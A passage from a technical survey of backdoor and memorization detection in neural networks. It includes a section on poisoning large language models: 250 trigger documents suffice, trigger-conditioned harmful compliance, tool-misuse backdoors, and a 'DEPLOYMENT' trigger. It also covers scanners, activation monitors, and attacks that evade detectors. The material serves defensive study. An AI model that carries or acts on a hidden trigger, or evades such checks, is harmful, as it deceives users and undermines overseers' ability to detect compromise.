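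It is hard to know which group to leave out because nobody can try every possible set of 500 examples. The detectors below pick a candidate group by looking for examples that share a label but that the network processes in an unusual way to reach that label.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give the example of a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit". A network recognizes ordinary speed-limit signs by their usual features, but it recognizes the altered ones by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The method looks for this difference in the last hidden layer:

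1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the last layer's activations for every training example.
2. Take one class at a time and compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
3. Split the class into two clusters.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters consists of altered examples.

The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even in an unaltered class. Unaltered classes usually split into roughly equal halves, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30. In an altered class, one cluster is about as large as the set of altered examples. A quick check is therefore whether one cluster is unexpectedly small.

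A slower check based on group removal worked best. Chen and colleagues train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the removed examples. They divide the number that receive their training label by the number that receive the most common other label. In ten test cases, this ratio was at most 0.13 for altered clusters and at least 3.5 for clusters from unaltered classes. The new network also gave 90 to 98% of the altered MNIST digits their original class. Identifying the original class helps distinguish an attack from a rare but correctly labelled group, which a network might also misclassify if it had not trained on any examples from that group.

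With 10% of each MNIST class altered, the clusters separated altered and ordinary digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. In the film reviews, the trigger was an odd signature at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative. The method still worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, so it can handle some natural variety.

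The method needs the trained network and a dataset that includes examples with the trigger, but it doesn't require trusted data or knowing which examples have the trigger. The result differs from what Gu and colleagues found for random wrong labels in ResNet-18 networks, where mislabelled images ended up among the images of their assigned class. Altered images share a trigger and often an original class, which probably keeps them together.

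### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a direction in which the altered examples pull a class apart. Their method uses the same kind of data, plus an upper limit on the number of altered examples. It takes an internal representation R(x) of each example in a class, subtracts the class average R̄, and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. Each example's score is

((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

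The method removes the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the assumed limit, and trains a new network on the rest. It therefore also discards some ordinary examples.

This works for a group because the altered examples add ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ, where ε is the altered share of the class and Δ is the difference between the average representations of altered and ordinary examples. With 5,000 ordinary images, ε(1 − ε) is about 0.083 for 500 altered images but about 0.0002 for a single one, which is roughly 400 times smaller.

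Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. For the 500 images, the averages have to be about 8σ apart. For a single image, the distance would have to be about 173σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a closer example might still stand out, but a search for the main direction of variation clearly favours groups.

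In the main experiments, the method usually left no more than ten altered images in the training set. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate in a network trained without the trigger. As with activation clustering, the signal appeared only in the learned representations, where the network had amplified the trigger, and not in the raw pixels.

### Separating examples by their gradients

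In the half-space example, altered and ordinary inputs differ in how strongly the score depends on t. Chan and Ong use this difference directly. For every example in a class, they calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. In a ReLU network, this gradient passes only through units that are on. It therefore depends on the activation pattern, but gives more weight to units that strongly affect the output.

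They treat each gradient as random noise plus, for altered examples only, a shared signal. The direction in which the gradients vary most then estimates this signal, and it looks much like the trigger when displayed as an image. They measure how far each example's gradient points in this direction and fit two bell curves to the results. The two curves nearly coincide in an unaltered class but are far apart in the attacker's class.

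Chan and Ong tested this on CIFAR-10, with 500 altered images in each of 18 attacks. The trigger was either one coloured pixel or a faint picture laid over the whole image. The method found 84 to 100% of the altered images and wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the ordinary images in the attacker's class. Activation clustering found fewer than half of the altered images in six of the 18 attacks. Chan and Ong suggest this is because classes such as cats and dogs produce more similar activations than different digits or traffic signs do. Their method also needs examples with the trigger in the data, but it doesn't need trusted examples or an estimate of how many are altered.

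In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) take gradients with respect to the activations inside the network instead of the input. They compare the direction of each example's gradient with that of an image known to be clean, so they need at least one trusted image per class as well as the suspect data. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, their method found 96.7% of the altered images on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Activation clustering found 6.6% of the altered images, and spectral signatures found 10.7%.

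The experimental setup explains part of this gap. Most of the attacks altered 5,000 of the 50,000 images and gave them all the same label, so about half of the images with that label had the trigger. Activation clustering relies on the altered group being the smaller one. When Yuan and colleagues spread the altered images over five classes, activation clustering found 86.9% of them. In most of the single-class attacks, the reported rates imply that the spectral method flagged only about 1,400 to 1,500 images, so it could not have found more than 30% of the 5,000 altered ones.

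But the spectral method did fail in one attack, where almost none of the images it flagged had the trigger. Activation clustering also found almost none of the altered examples when the attack changed only 0.5% of the training set, whereas the gradient method still found around 90% of them.

### Active paths

The active-paths method makes the most direct use of linear regions. An active path is a chain of weights that leads from an input feature to the output through units that are on. Adding up all the paths from a feature gives its slope β in the affine formula for the current region. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, multiply the slope of feature j by its value to get its contribution to the output for example i:

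φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼxᵢⱼ.

In the half-space example, the formula on the trigger's side is x + 20t − 14. The trigger contributes 20 to the score of every altered example and nothing to the others. The method works as follows:

1. Run the data through the network and calculate every feature's contribution for every example.
2. Compress the contributions and group examples with similar ones.
3. Compare each group's average contributions with those of the largest group, which should represent normal behaviour.
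4. Inspect the features that differ most.

The method compares formulas, regardless of whether two examples are in the same linear region. Thousands of altered examples can each have their own region and still form one group, because the trigger makes a similar contribution in all of them. The method would miss the hand-built bump from the first section, because the slope on the flat top is 1, the same as in the untouched regions on either side. The bump changes only the constant term, which the contributions leave out.

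Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a network that distinguishes malicious from harmless internet traffic. The network had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was a value of 66 in a field that records how many more network hops a packet can make. The field normally ranged from 62 to 64. They put the trigger in 1% of the training records and labelled the malicious ones among them as harmless.

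Among the records that the network classified as harmless, the method found two main groups. One contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66, while the other contained only three records with that value. When the trigger used two fields, the groups were less distinct, and the suspicious group contained 3,143 of the 3,573 records with the trigger (88%).

The paths also helped remove the backdoor without retraining. Høyheim and colleagues took the paths common in the suspicious group and deleted the weights on them that connected the trigger field to the first hidden layer. This raised the share of malicious records with the trigger that the network recognized from 5% to 91%, about the same as for malicious records without the trigger.

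The method works only if the trigger appears often enough in the data to form a group. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from a legitimate feature that matters a lot for some records, so a specialist has to judge the result. The evidence comes from one dataset of simulated attacks and a small network in which the researchers planted a backdoor. It is still the clearest case here of the partition helping to find a backdoor.

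### A distinctive feature in one training image

A network can also learn a trigger-like feature from a single example, without any attacker. Suppose a hospital removes patients' names from its X-rays but misses one. A network trained on these images might learn to associate that name with that patient's diagnosis.

In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) added a small letter to the corner of one training image and kept its correct label. After training, they added the same letter to other images and measured how much the network's predictions changed. To rule out a general reaction to any odd patch, they subtracted the change caused by random patches of the same size.

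The networks memorized the letter in some cases. In tests with 100 different MNIST images, the letter raised the average probability of the image's label by four to six percentage points compared with random patches in the five strongest cases. Other images showed no such effect, and retraining with a different random seed could reverse the result. Dropout, data augmentation and batch normalization did not prevent the memorization, and in several tests the effect was larger with them. Memorization also began early in training, so stopping early did not prevent it.

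In one MNIST network, a unit in the last hidden layer responded to the letter but not to random patches. The network had learned the feature from a single image, as with a memorized example, yet the unit could respond wherever the letter appeared, as with a backdoor trigger. Hartley and Tsaftaris consider backdoor attacks fundamentally different because an attacker chooses the trigger to control predictions.

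A search for memorized labels could easily miss such a case. If the rest of the image is typical, a network trained without the image would still predict its label, so the image's memorization score would be low. Self-influence may work better. Adding the letter to the MNIST image with the lowest self-influence raised its TracIn score from nearly zero to about 75,000, slightly above the highest score in the unaltered dataset. That test covered only two images. To measure the feature's effect, one would retrain with the letter removed from the image and compare the two networks' predictions on other images that contain the letter.

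### Backdoors in language models

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish altered documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of these documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe the danger in terms of that percentage, which would make large models very hard to attack.

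The 72 models in the study had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each altered document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

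The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many altered ones were needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the absolute number of altered examples also determines success for backdoors that make an AI agent misuse its software tools. But when altered examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger.

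Retraining scores would probably also miss a backdoor planted with 250 altered documents. Zhang and colleagues estimated counterfactual memorization with models trained on a random quarter of the documents. A random quarter would include about 62 of the 250, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. Probably none of the models would have the backdoor, so comparing those trained with and without a particular altered document would show no effect. With larger subsets, nearly every model might have the backdoor, and the comparison would again show no effect.

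The half-space picture is also too simple for language models. In a second experiment, a trigger made the models switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases rarely did, so the set of inputs that activate a backdoor can be quite narrow. A trigger can also be ordinary context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models whose behavior depends on the year stated in their instructions. No single input value corresponds to such a trigger, though a single activation value inside the model may.

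Detection works fairly well for some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner designed to reconstruct a trigger without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. On models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

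*Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that simple classifiers trained on internal activations could detect when backdoored test models were about to misbehave. The classifiers ranked these cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples did not include the trigger. But this kind of monitor raises an alarm only once someone uses the trigger, so it doesn't find the trigger in advance.

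A detector can also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful phrase whenever a prompt begins with a special "DEPLOYMENT" marker. The method's top-ranked prompts were about being deployed, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would know to search prompts about deployment but would still have to find the exact wording.

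Results on a few known backdoors may not apply to others. According to *BackFlush* (2026), many existing detectors rely on triggers having a narrow, explicit form, and most need repeated fine-tuning or a compute-intensive search. *ToxScreen* (2026) therefore provides a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, several kinds of trigger and four different attack goals. It assumes that the defender has no clean version of the model to compare against, which is realistic for someone who downloads a model from the internet.

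### Limits on detection

No test can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Høyheim and colleagues cite 2022 theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues which shows, broadly, that a sufficiently careful attacker can build a backdoor that practical tests cannot distinguish from normal behaviour. Ordinary backdoors may still be detectable, but a clean result rules out only the kinds that the detector can find. Researchers have also developed ways to verify that certain kinds are absent, and to remove possible backdoors without detecting them first.

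Practical attacks have improved as well. In 2018, Tran and colleagues expected spectral signatures to be an obstacle for attackers, and Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering. But attackers can target a method that relies on one visible difference, and Yuan and colleagues describe later attacks that deliberately make altered and ordinary examples produce similar activations.

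### What the partition can contribute

How useful the partition is depends on what the investigator has. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences similarly, by whether the defender has the training data, a finished model or only the inputs that people send to it.

When the training data are available, they include the altered examples, but nobody knows which ones they are. The partition gives each example a slope and an activation pattern, so a detector can group examples whose slopes and patterns are similar. Counting the examples in each region adds no information. Retraining without a suspicious group is a much stronger test than removing its members one by one.

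If examples with the trigger are available, for instance because someone caught an attack in progress or found a suspicious sticker, one can run the same inputs through the network with and without the trigger and list the units that switch. A unit that switches for nearly all the inputs, whatever else they show, is a good candidate for part of the backdoor. Many harmless units will switch too, so one has to turn off the candidates and check whether the trigger stops working.

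When only the model is available, the boundary that the trigger crosses is still there, but nothing distinguishes it from thousands of others. A set of clean inputs helps a little, because a unit that responds only to the trigger stays off for all of them. Chen and colleagues describe a defence that removes units which are inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes the network. This can lower accuracy, and an inactive unit may instead be unused or needed for rare inputs. Without any data, one has to search for the trigger itself. Zhu and colleagues' idea of looking for places with unusually many regions might suggest where to start, but a backdoor need not create such a place, since the half-space example adds only one boundary.

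## Which examples the measures agree on

Many of the tests so far used labels that researchers had changed on purpose. On unaltered data, researchers compare each image's Feldman memorization score with its score on a measure that takes less compute, and usually report the Spearman rank correlation between the two.

### Cheap substitutes for the memorization score

*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) compares six measures with the score. Four are averages over the training epochs: the probability of the training label (confidence), the highest probability of any class, the entropy, and whether the prediction was right. The fifth, holdout retraining, trains the finished network further on the test images and records how much its predictions for each training image change. The sixth is the loss curvature around the input. The table leaves out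 the signs of the correlations, since confidence falls as memorization rises.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Extra time on CIFAR-10, relative to one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Average highest probability | 0.76 | 0.87 | 20% |
| Average entropy | 0.75 | 0.80 | 27% |
| Average accuracy | 0.71 | 0.89 | 17% |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 197% |
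| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 16% |

Average confidence agreed best with the score on both datasets. Curvature agreed less well and took more than ten times as long to compute. Most of the correlations are higher on CIFAR-100, probably because more of its images have scores well above zero. When most scores are close to zero, their order is largely noise.

Other measures from the training history give similar figures. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a 2022 finding of a 0.78 correlation between the memorization score and a network's error on an example (the distance between its predicted probabilities and the label).

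*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* reports a correlation of 0.83 on CIFAR-100 between the time at which a network learns an example for good and the example's estimated memorization score. The researchers estimated these scores from 250 small ResNet-18 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. For 150 images, they also measured the scores directly by retraining without each image in turn, as Feldman's definition requires. The estimated scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the direct scores, while learning time correlated with them much more weakly.

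Learning time may not track the direct score closely, even though it tracks the estimate and the estimate tracks the direct score. They argue that it should, but two measures that correlate with a third at 0.83 and 0.71 could correlate with each other at only 0.20. The weak result is also only weak evidence against learning time, because the direct scores came from just one network per missing image and were noisy.

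Two measures taken from the same training history can still differ. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.56 between when a network first learns an example and how often it later forgets it. Noise in the forgetting counts can't explain this, because counts summed over five runs correlated at 0.976 with counts from five other runs.

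A correlation of 0.7 with the memorization score may also be less impressive than it looks. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) computed average loss, area under the margin, forgetting counts and other scores in 40 ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A single factor, roughly how difficult an image is, explained most of the variation in all of the scores. A new measure can therefore correlate quite well with the memorization score just by picking out difficult images. Kwok and colleagues conclude that a proxy needs a very high correlation with its target to be more similar to it than unrelated scores already are.

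They also found that rankings from a few runs are unreliable for individual images. When they averaged each score over five runs and repeated this with five new runs, the typical image moved by 3 to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places in a ranking of 50,000. Difficult images, which are the ones a memorization detector is meant to find, generally varied most.

In language models, the link between difficulty and memorization depends on repetition. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found a weak correlation for texts that appeared once in training, but a strong one for texts repeated many times. A model may not learn a difficult text from a single exposure.

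All these comparisons assume that no one supplied training data designed to distort the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) found that people who supply training data can manipulate both memorization scores and the substitutes that take less compute.

### A good correlation can miss the top of the list

Finding memorized examples depends mostly on the top of the ranking, but a rank correlation covers the whole dataset. Suppose a measure orders 50,000 images as the memorization score does, except that the top 5,000 are shuffled at random. The correlation is still 0.999, but only about 50 of the 500 most memorized images remain in the measure's top 500. A measure that ranks those 500 images highest and puts the rest in random order has a correlation of just 0.03.

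Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, report both numbers. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 until it fitted every training label, and compared several measures of the finished network with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. Their own measure uses the scores that the network gives to the 100 classes, before it turns them into probabilities. These scores place each image at a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the method checks how well other images of the same class cover that point:

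1. Define the similarity of two points at distance d as exp(−td), where t is a chosen scale.
2. Give every point x in a set X a weight w(x), such that the weighted similarities add up to exactly 1 at each point of the set.
3. At any location z, the magnitude potential is the sum of exp(−t·d(z, x))·w(x) over the set. It is near 1 where the set covers z well and near 0 far away.
4. For each training image, divide the potential of its own class by the potential of all classes, leaving out the image itself. A low ratio suggests memorization.

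Points in a tight cluster share their weight, so a hundred nearly identical images count for little more than one. Suppose t is 1, all deer sit at one point, and all horses sit at another point 3 units away. An image labelled "horse" lies 1 unit from the deer and 2 from the horses. The potential of the horses there is e⁻² = 0.135, and the potential of both classes together is (e⁻¹ + e⁻²)/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.479, so the ratio is 0.28. With the label "deer" it would be 0.77. If the network gave the image the same scores as the horses, the ratio would be 1 and would not reveal the wrong label.

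The table again leaves out the signs. A random selection of 500 images would contain about five of the 500 most memorized.

| Measure in the finished network | Rank correlation | Found among the 500 most memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.507 | 19 |
| Highest class probability | 0.507 | 19 |
| Lead over the strongest competitor | 0.655 | 18 |
| Entropy | 0.661 | 19 |
| Magnitude potential ratio, t = 0.05 | 0.620 | 60 |
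| Magnitude potential ratio, t = 0.20 | 0.763 | 88 |
| Magnitude potential ratio, t = 0.25 | 0.675 | 50 |

(The first two rows agree because the network predicts every training label, so the highest probability is always that of the label.)

Loss correlates moderately with the score but finds only 19 of the top 500 examples, and entropy finds no more despite a clearly higher correlation. The magnitude potential ratio with t = 0.05 correlates less well than entropy but finds three times as many. Even the best setting misses more than 80% of the top 500.

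Part of this shortfall may come from ties. Torkamani and colleagues show several images with the maximum score of 1.00. If 2,000 images shared that score, the "top 500" would be an arbitrary quarter of them, and a perfect detector would find only about 125 of those 500. Nearly all of the 32 images with the lowest ratio had a score of 1.00, so the very top of the ranking seems accurate. Ties affect every row of the table, though, so they don't explain why the ratio finds more than the loss does.

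Choosing t is harder. Torkamani and colleagues did it mainly by trial and error, and someone without memorization scores to check against could easily choose a worse value. The baselines are also weak, because they use only the finished network. On the same dataset and type of network, Zhao and Triantafillou's confidence averaged over training reached 0.91. The two groups trained their networks differently, and the 0.91 figure doesn't measure how many of the top 500 that method would find, but anyone who can record the training history should probably start with it.

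### Random-label heads

One measure doesn't agree with the memorization score at all. Becker and colleagues, in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how easily one could attach an arbitrary label to each image:

1. Give every training image a random label in addition to its real one, and keep it fixed. For CIFAR-100 there are 10,000 random labels, so about five images share each one.
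2. Add a second output layer, the random-label head, next to the usual classifier. Both receive the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Train them together, but let errors on the random labels change only the new head, so that the rest of the network learns as it normally would.
4. Record how often the head predicts the random labels correctly. For a score per image, average over 50 training runs.

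The idea comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a family of models is. For two classes it is

E[max_h (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ)],

where the σᵢ are random labels of +1 or −1 for m examples, and the maximum picks the model h that fits them best. A family that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. Nobody can search through every possible network, so the head tests what one trained network's features make possible.

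In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head reached about 70% accuracy with 100,000 possible labels. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before the gap between training and test accuracy opened. The head failed on an untrained network, even when Becker and colleagues froze the network and trained the head separately. This is an advantage over counting single-point regions, because untrained networks already put nearly every image in its own region.

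They then added a penalty that trains the other layers to make the random labels unpredictable. With 10% of the ImageNet labels changed, the penalty lowered the network's accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. In a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the penalized network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images. Networks therefore seem to need whatever the head measures to learn both wrong labels and rare examples.

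Yet on CIFAR-100, the head's accuracy on single images had a Pearson correlation of only 0.08 with the memorization score (Pearson's compares values rather than ranks). Noise can't be the reason, because repeated estimates of the head's accuracy correlated at about 0.9. Becker and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the memorization score really measures generalization. They add that two images that resemble each other but nothing else in the dataset would both get low scores even if the network had memorized them.

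The memorization score is the probability that networks trained with an example predict its label, minus the probability that networks trained without it do. Only the second probability measures generalization. Suppose that 10% of networks trained without image A predict its label, and the same is true of image B. Networks trained with the images always predict A's label but predict B's only 10% of the time. Generalization is equally poor for both, but A has a score of 0.9 and B has a score of 0. Zhao and Triantafillou mention a separate measure, the C-score, that resembles the generalization part alone.

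The objection is stronger for networks that fit every label, because only the second probability then varies between images. But a high score still means that the network learned the label from the image itself. Meeus and colleagues confirmed the point about similar images in their experiments with near-duplicates.

The low correlation makes sense if the two measures capture different properties. A head can learn a random label for a typical photograph of a deer if the last hidden layer keeps enough detail to distinguish it from other deer. The network's prediction of "deer" doesn't depend on that detail, because thousands of other photographs support the label. The photograph can therefore have high random-label accuracy and a memorization score of zero. Like a search for unique activation patterns, the head doesn't test whether the real label depends on the image. A useful control would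 be to train a head on held-out images with random labels. If that head did equally well, the method would be measuring how much detail the network keeps about images in general.

The penalty experiments are consistent with this. A network that keeps less detail about individual images has more trouble fitting wrong labels, so the two kinds of memorization can rise and fall together across networks. But we can't infer from that pattern which images a given network has memorized.

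### Comparisons with region measures

A limited literature search found no study that compares individual images' memorization scores with the number of training points in their linear region, the region's size or the local complexity. The closest comparison uses decision regions. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* measures how far an image must be changed before the predicted class changes, using two adversarial attack methods. For the 150 CIFAR-100 images with direct scores, both distances correlated with the score much more weakly than the estimate from random halves did. Learning time also did poorly on those images, despite its correlation of 0.83 with the estimated scores, so this small test can't rule out that the distances contain some information about memorization.

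There is also a comparison with an image's position in the last hidden layer. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, sorted training images by their distance from the average of all activations in that layer and took three groups of 3,000. If memorized images sat apart from the rest, the most distant group should have had the highest scores. It had the lowest:

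| Distance from the average | Mean score, CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Mean score, CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Intermediate | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Closer | 0.39 | 0.32 |

A likely reason is that a network moves easily recognized images far from the overall average, in the direction of their class, and leaves ambiguous ones closer to it. Scores in each group ranged from 0 to 1, so position alone is a poor guide to any one image's score. An image far from the average can still have many close neighbours, so this comparison doesn't test whether memorized images lie in small or sparsely populated regions.

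*Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) also addresses a closely related question. It models how densely the images of each class fill a network's internal space and relates this to memorization. But the density of the data doesn't determine the number of region boundaries, since a densely populated area can have few or many.

### Five kinds of example

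The table below shows whether each measure would flag an example as suspicious, based on these comparisons and the evidence on each detector. The entries are for a wide network that has fitted its training labels. Cells marked "E" rest mainly on experiments, and those marked "R" rest mainly on reasoning. A near-duplicate has the same, correct label as its copy, and a backdoor example is one of several hundred altered images with the same trigger.

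| Example | Region count | Local complexity | Decision regions | Retraining score | Self-influence | Training history | Input curvature | Backdoor detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | yes (R) | unclear (R) | depends on width (E) | yes (E) | yes (E) | yes (E) | yes (E) | no (R) |
| Rare | yes (R) | unclear (R) | unclear (R) | yes (E) | often (R) | often (E) | often (E) | no (R) |
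| Near-duplicate | unclear (R) | unclear (R) | no (R) | no (E) | no (R) | no (R) | no (E) | no (R) |
| Backdoor | yes (R) | unclear (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | no (R) | unclear (R) | usually (E) |
| Ordinary | yes (E) | some (R) | some (R) | no (E) | few (E) | few (E) | few (E) | few (E) |

Retraining scores, self-influence, training history and curvature agree best on mislabelled examples. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) found that replacing an MNIST digit's label with a random one greatly raised its estimated retraining score. All four measures also tend to flag rare examples, so their agreement doesn't show that a label is wrong. The evidence on rare examples is indirect for training history and curvature. Both correlate with the memorization score on unaltered datasets, where many of the highest-scoring images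 are rare.

Their agreement on near-duplicates is misleading in the other direction, because all four give low scores even if the network has memorized both copies.

The region count's "yes" for ordinary examples is its one cell with direct experimental support, and it makes the others in the column uninformative.

The backdoor row is the least certain. The network should learn several hundred altered images early, much as it learns a cluster of similar wrong labels. One could check this by planting a backdoor in CIFAR-10 and comparing every measure for the altered images with its value for correctly labelled images of the same class. The result might differ for a weak trigger, or one in only a few images, because the network would then have to learn more from each altered image.
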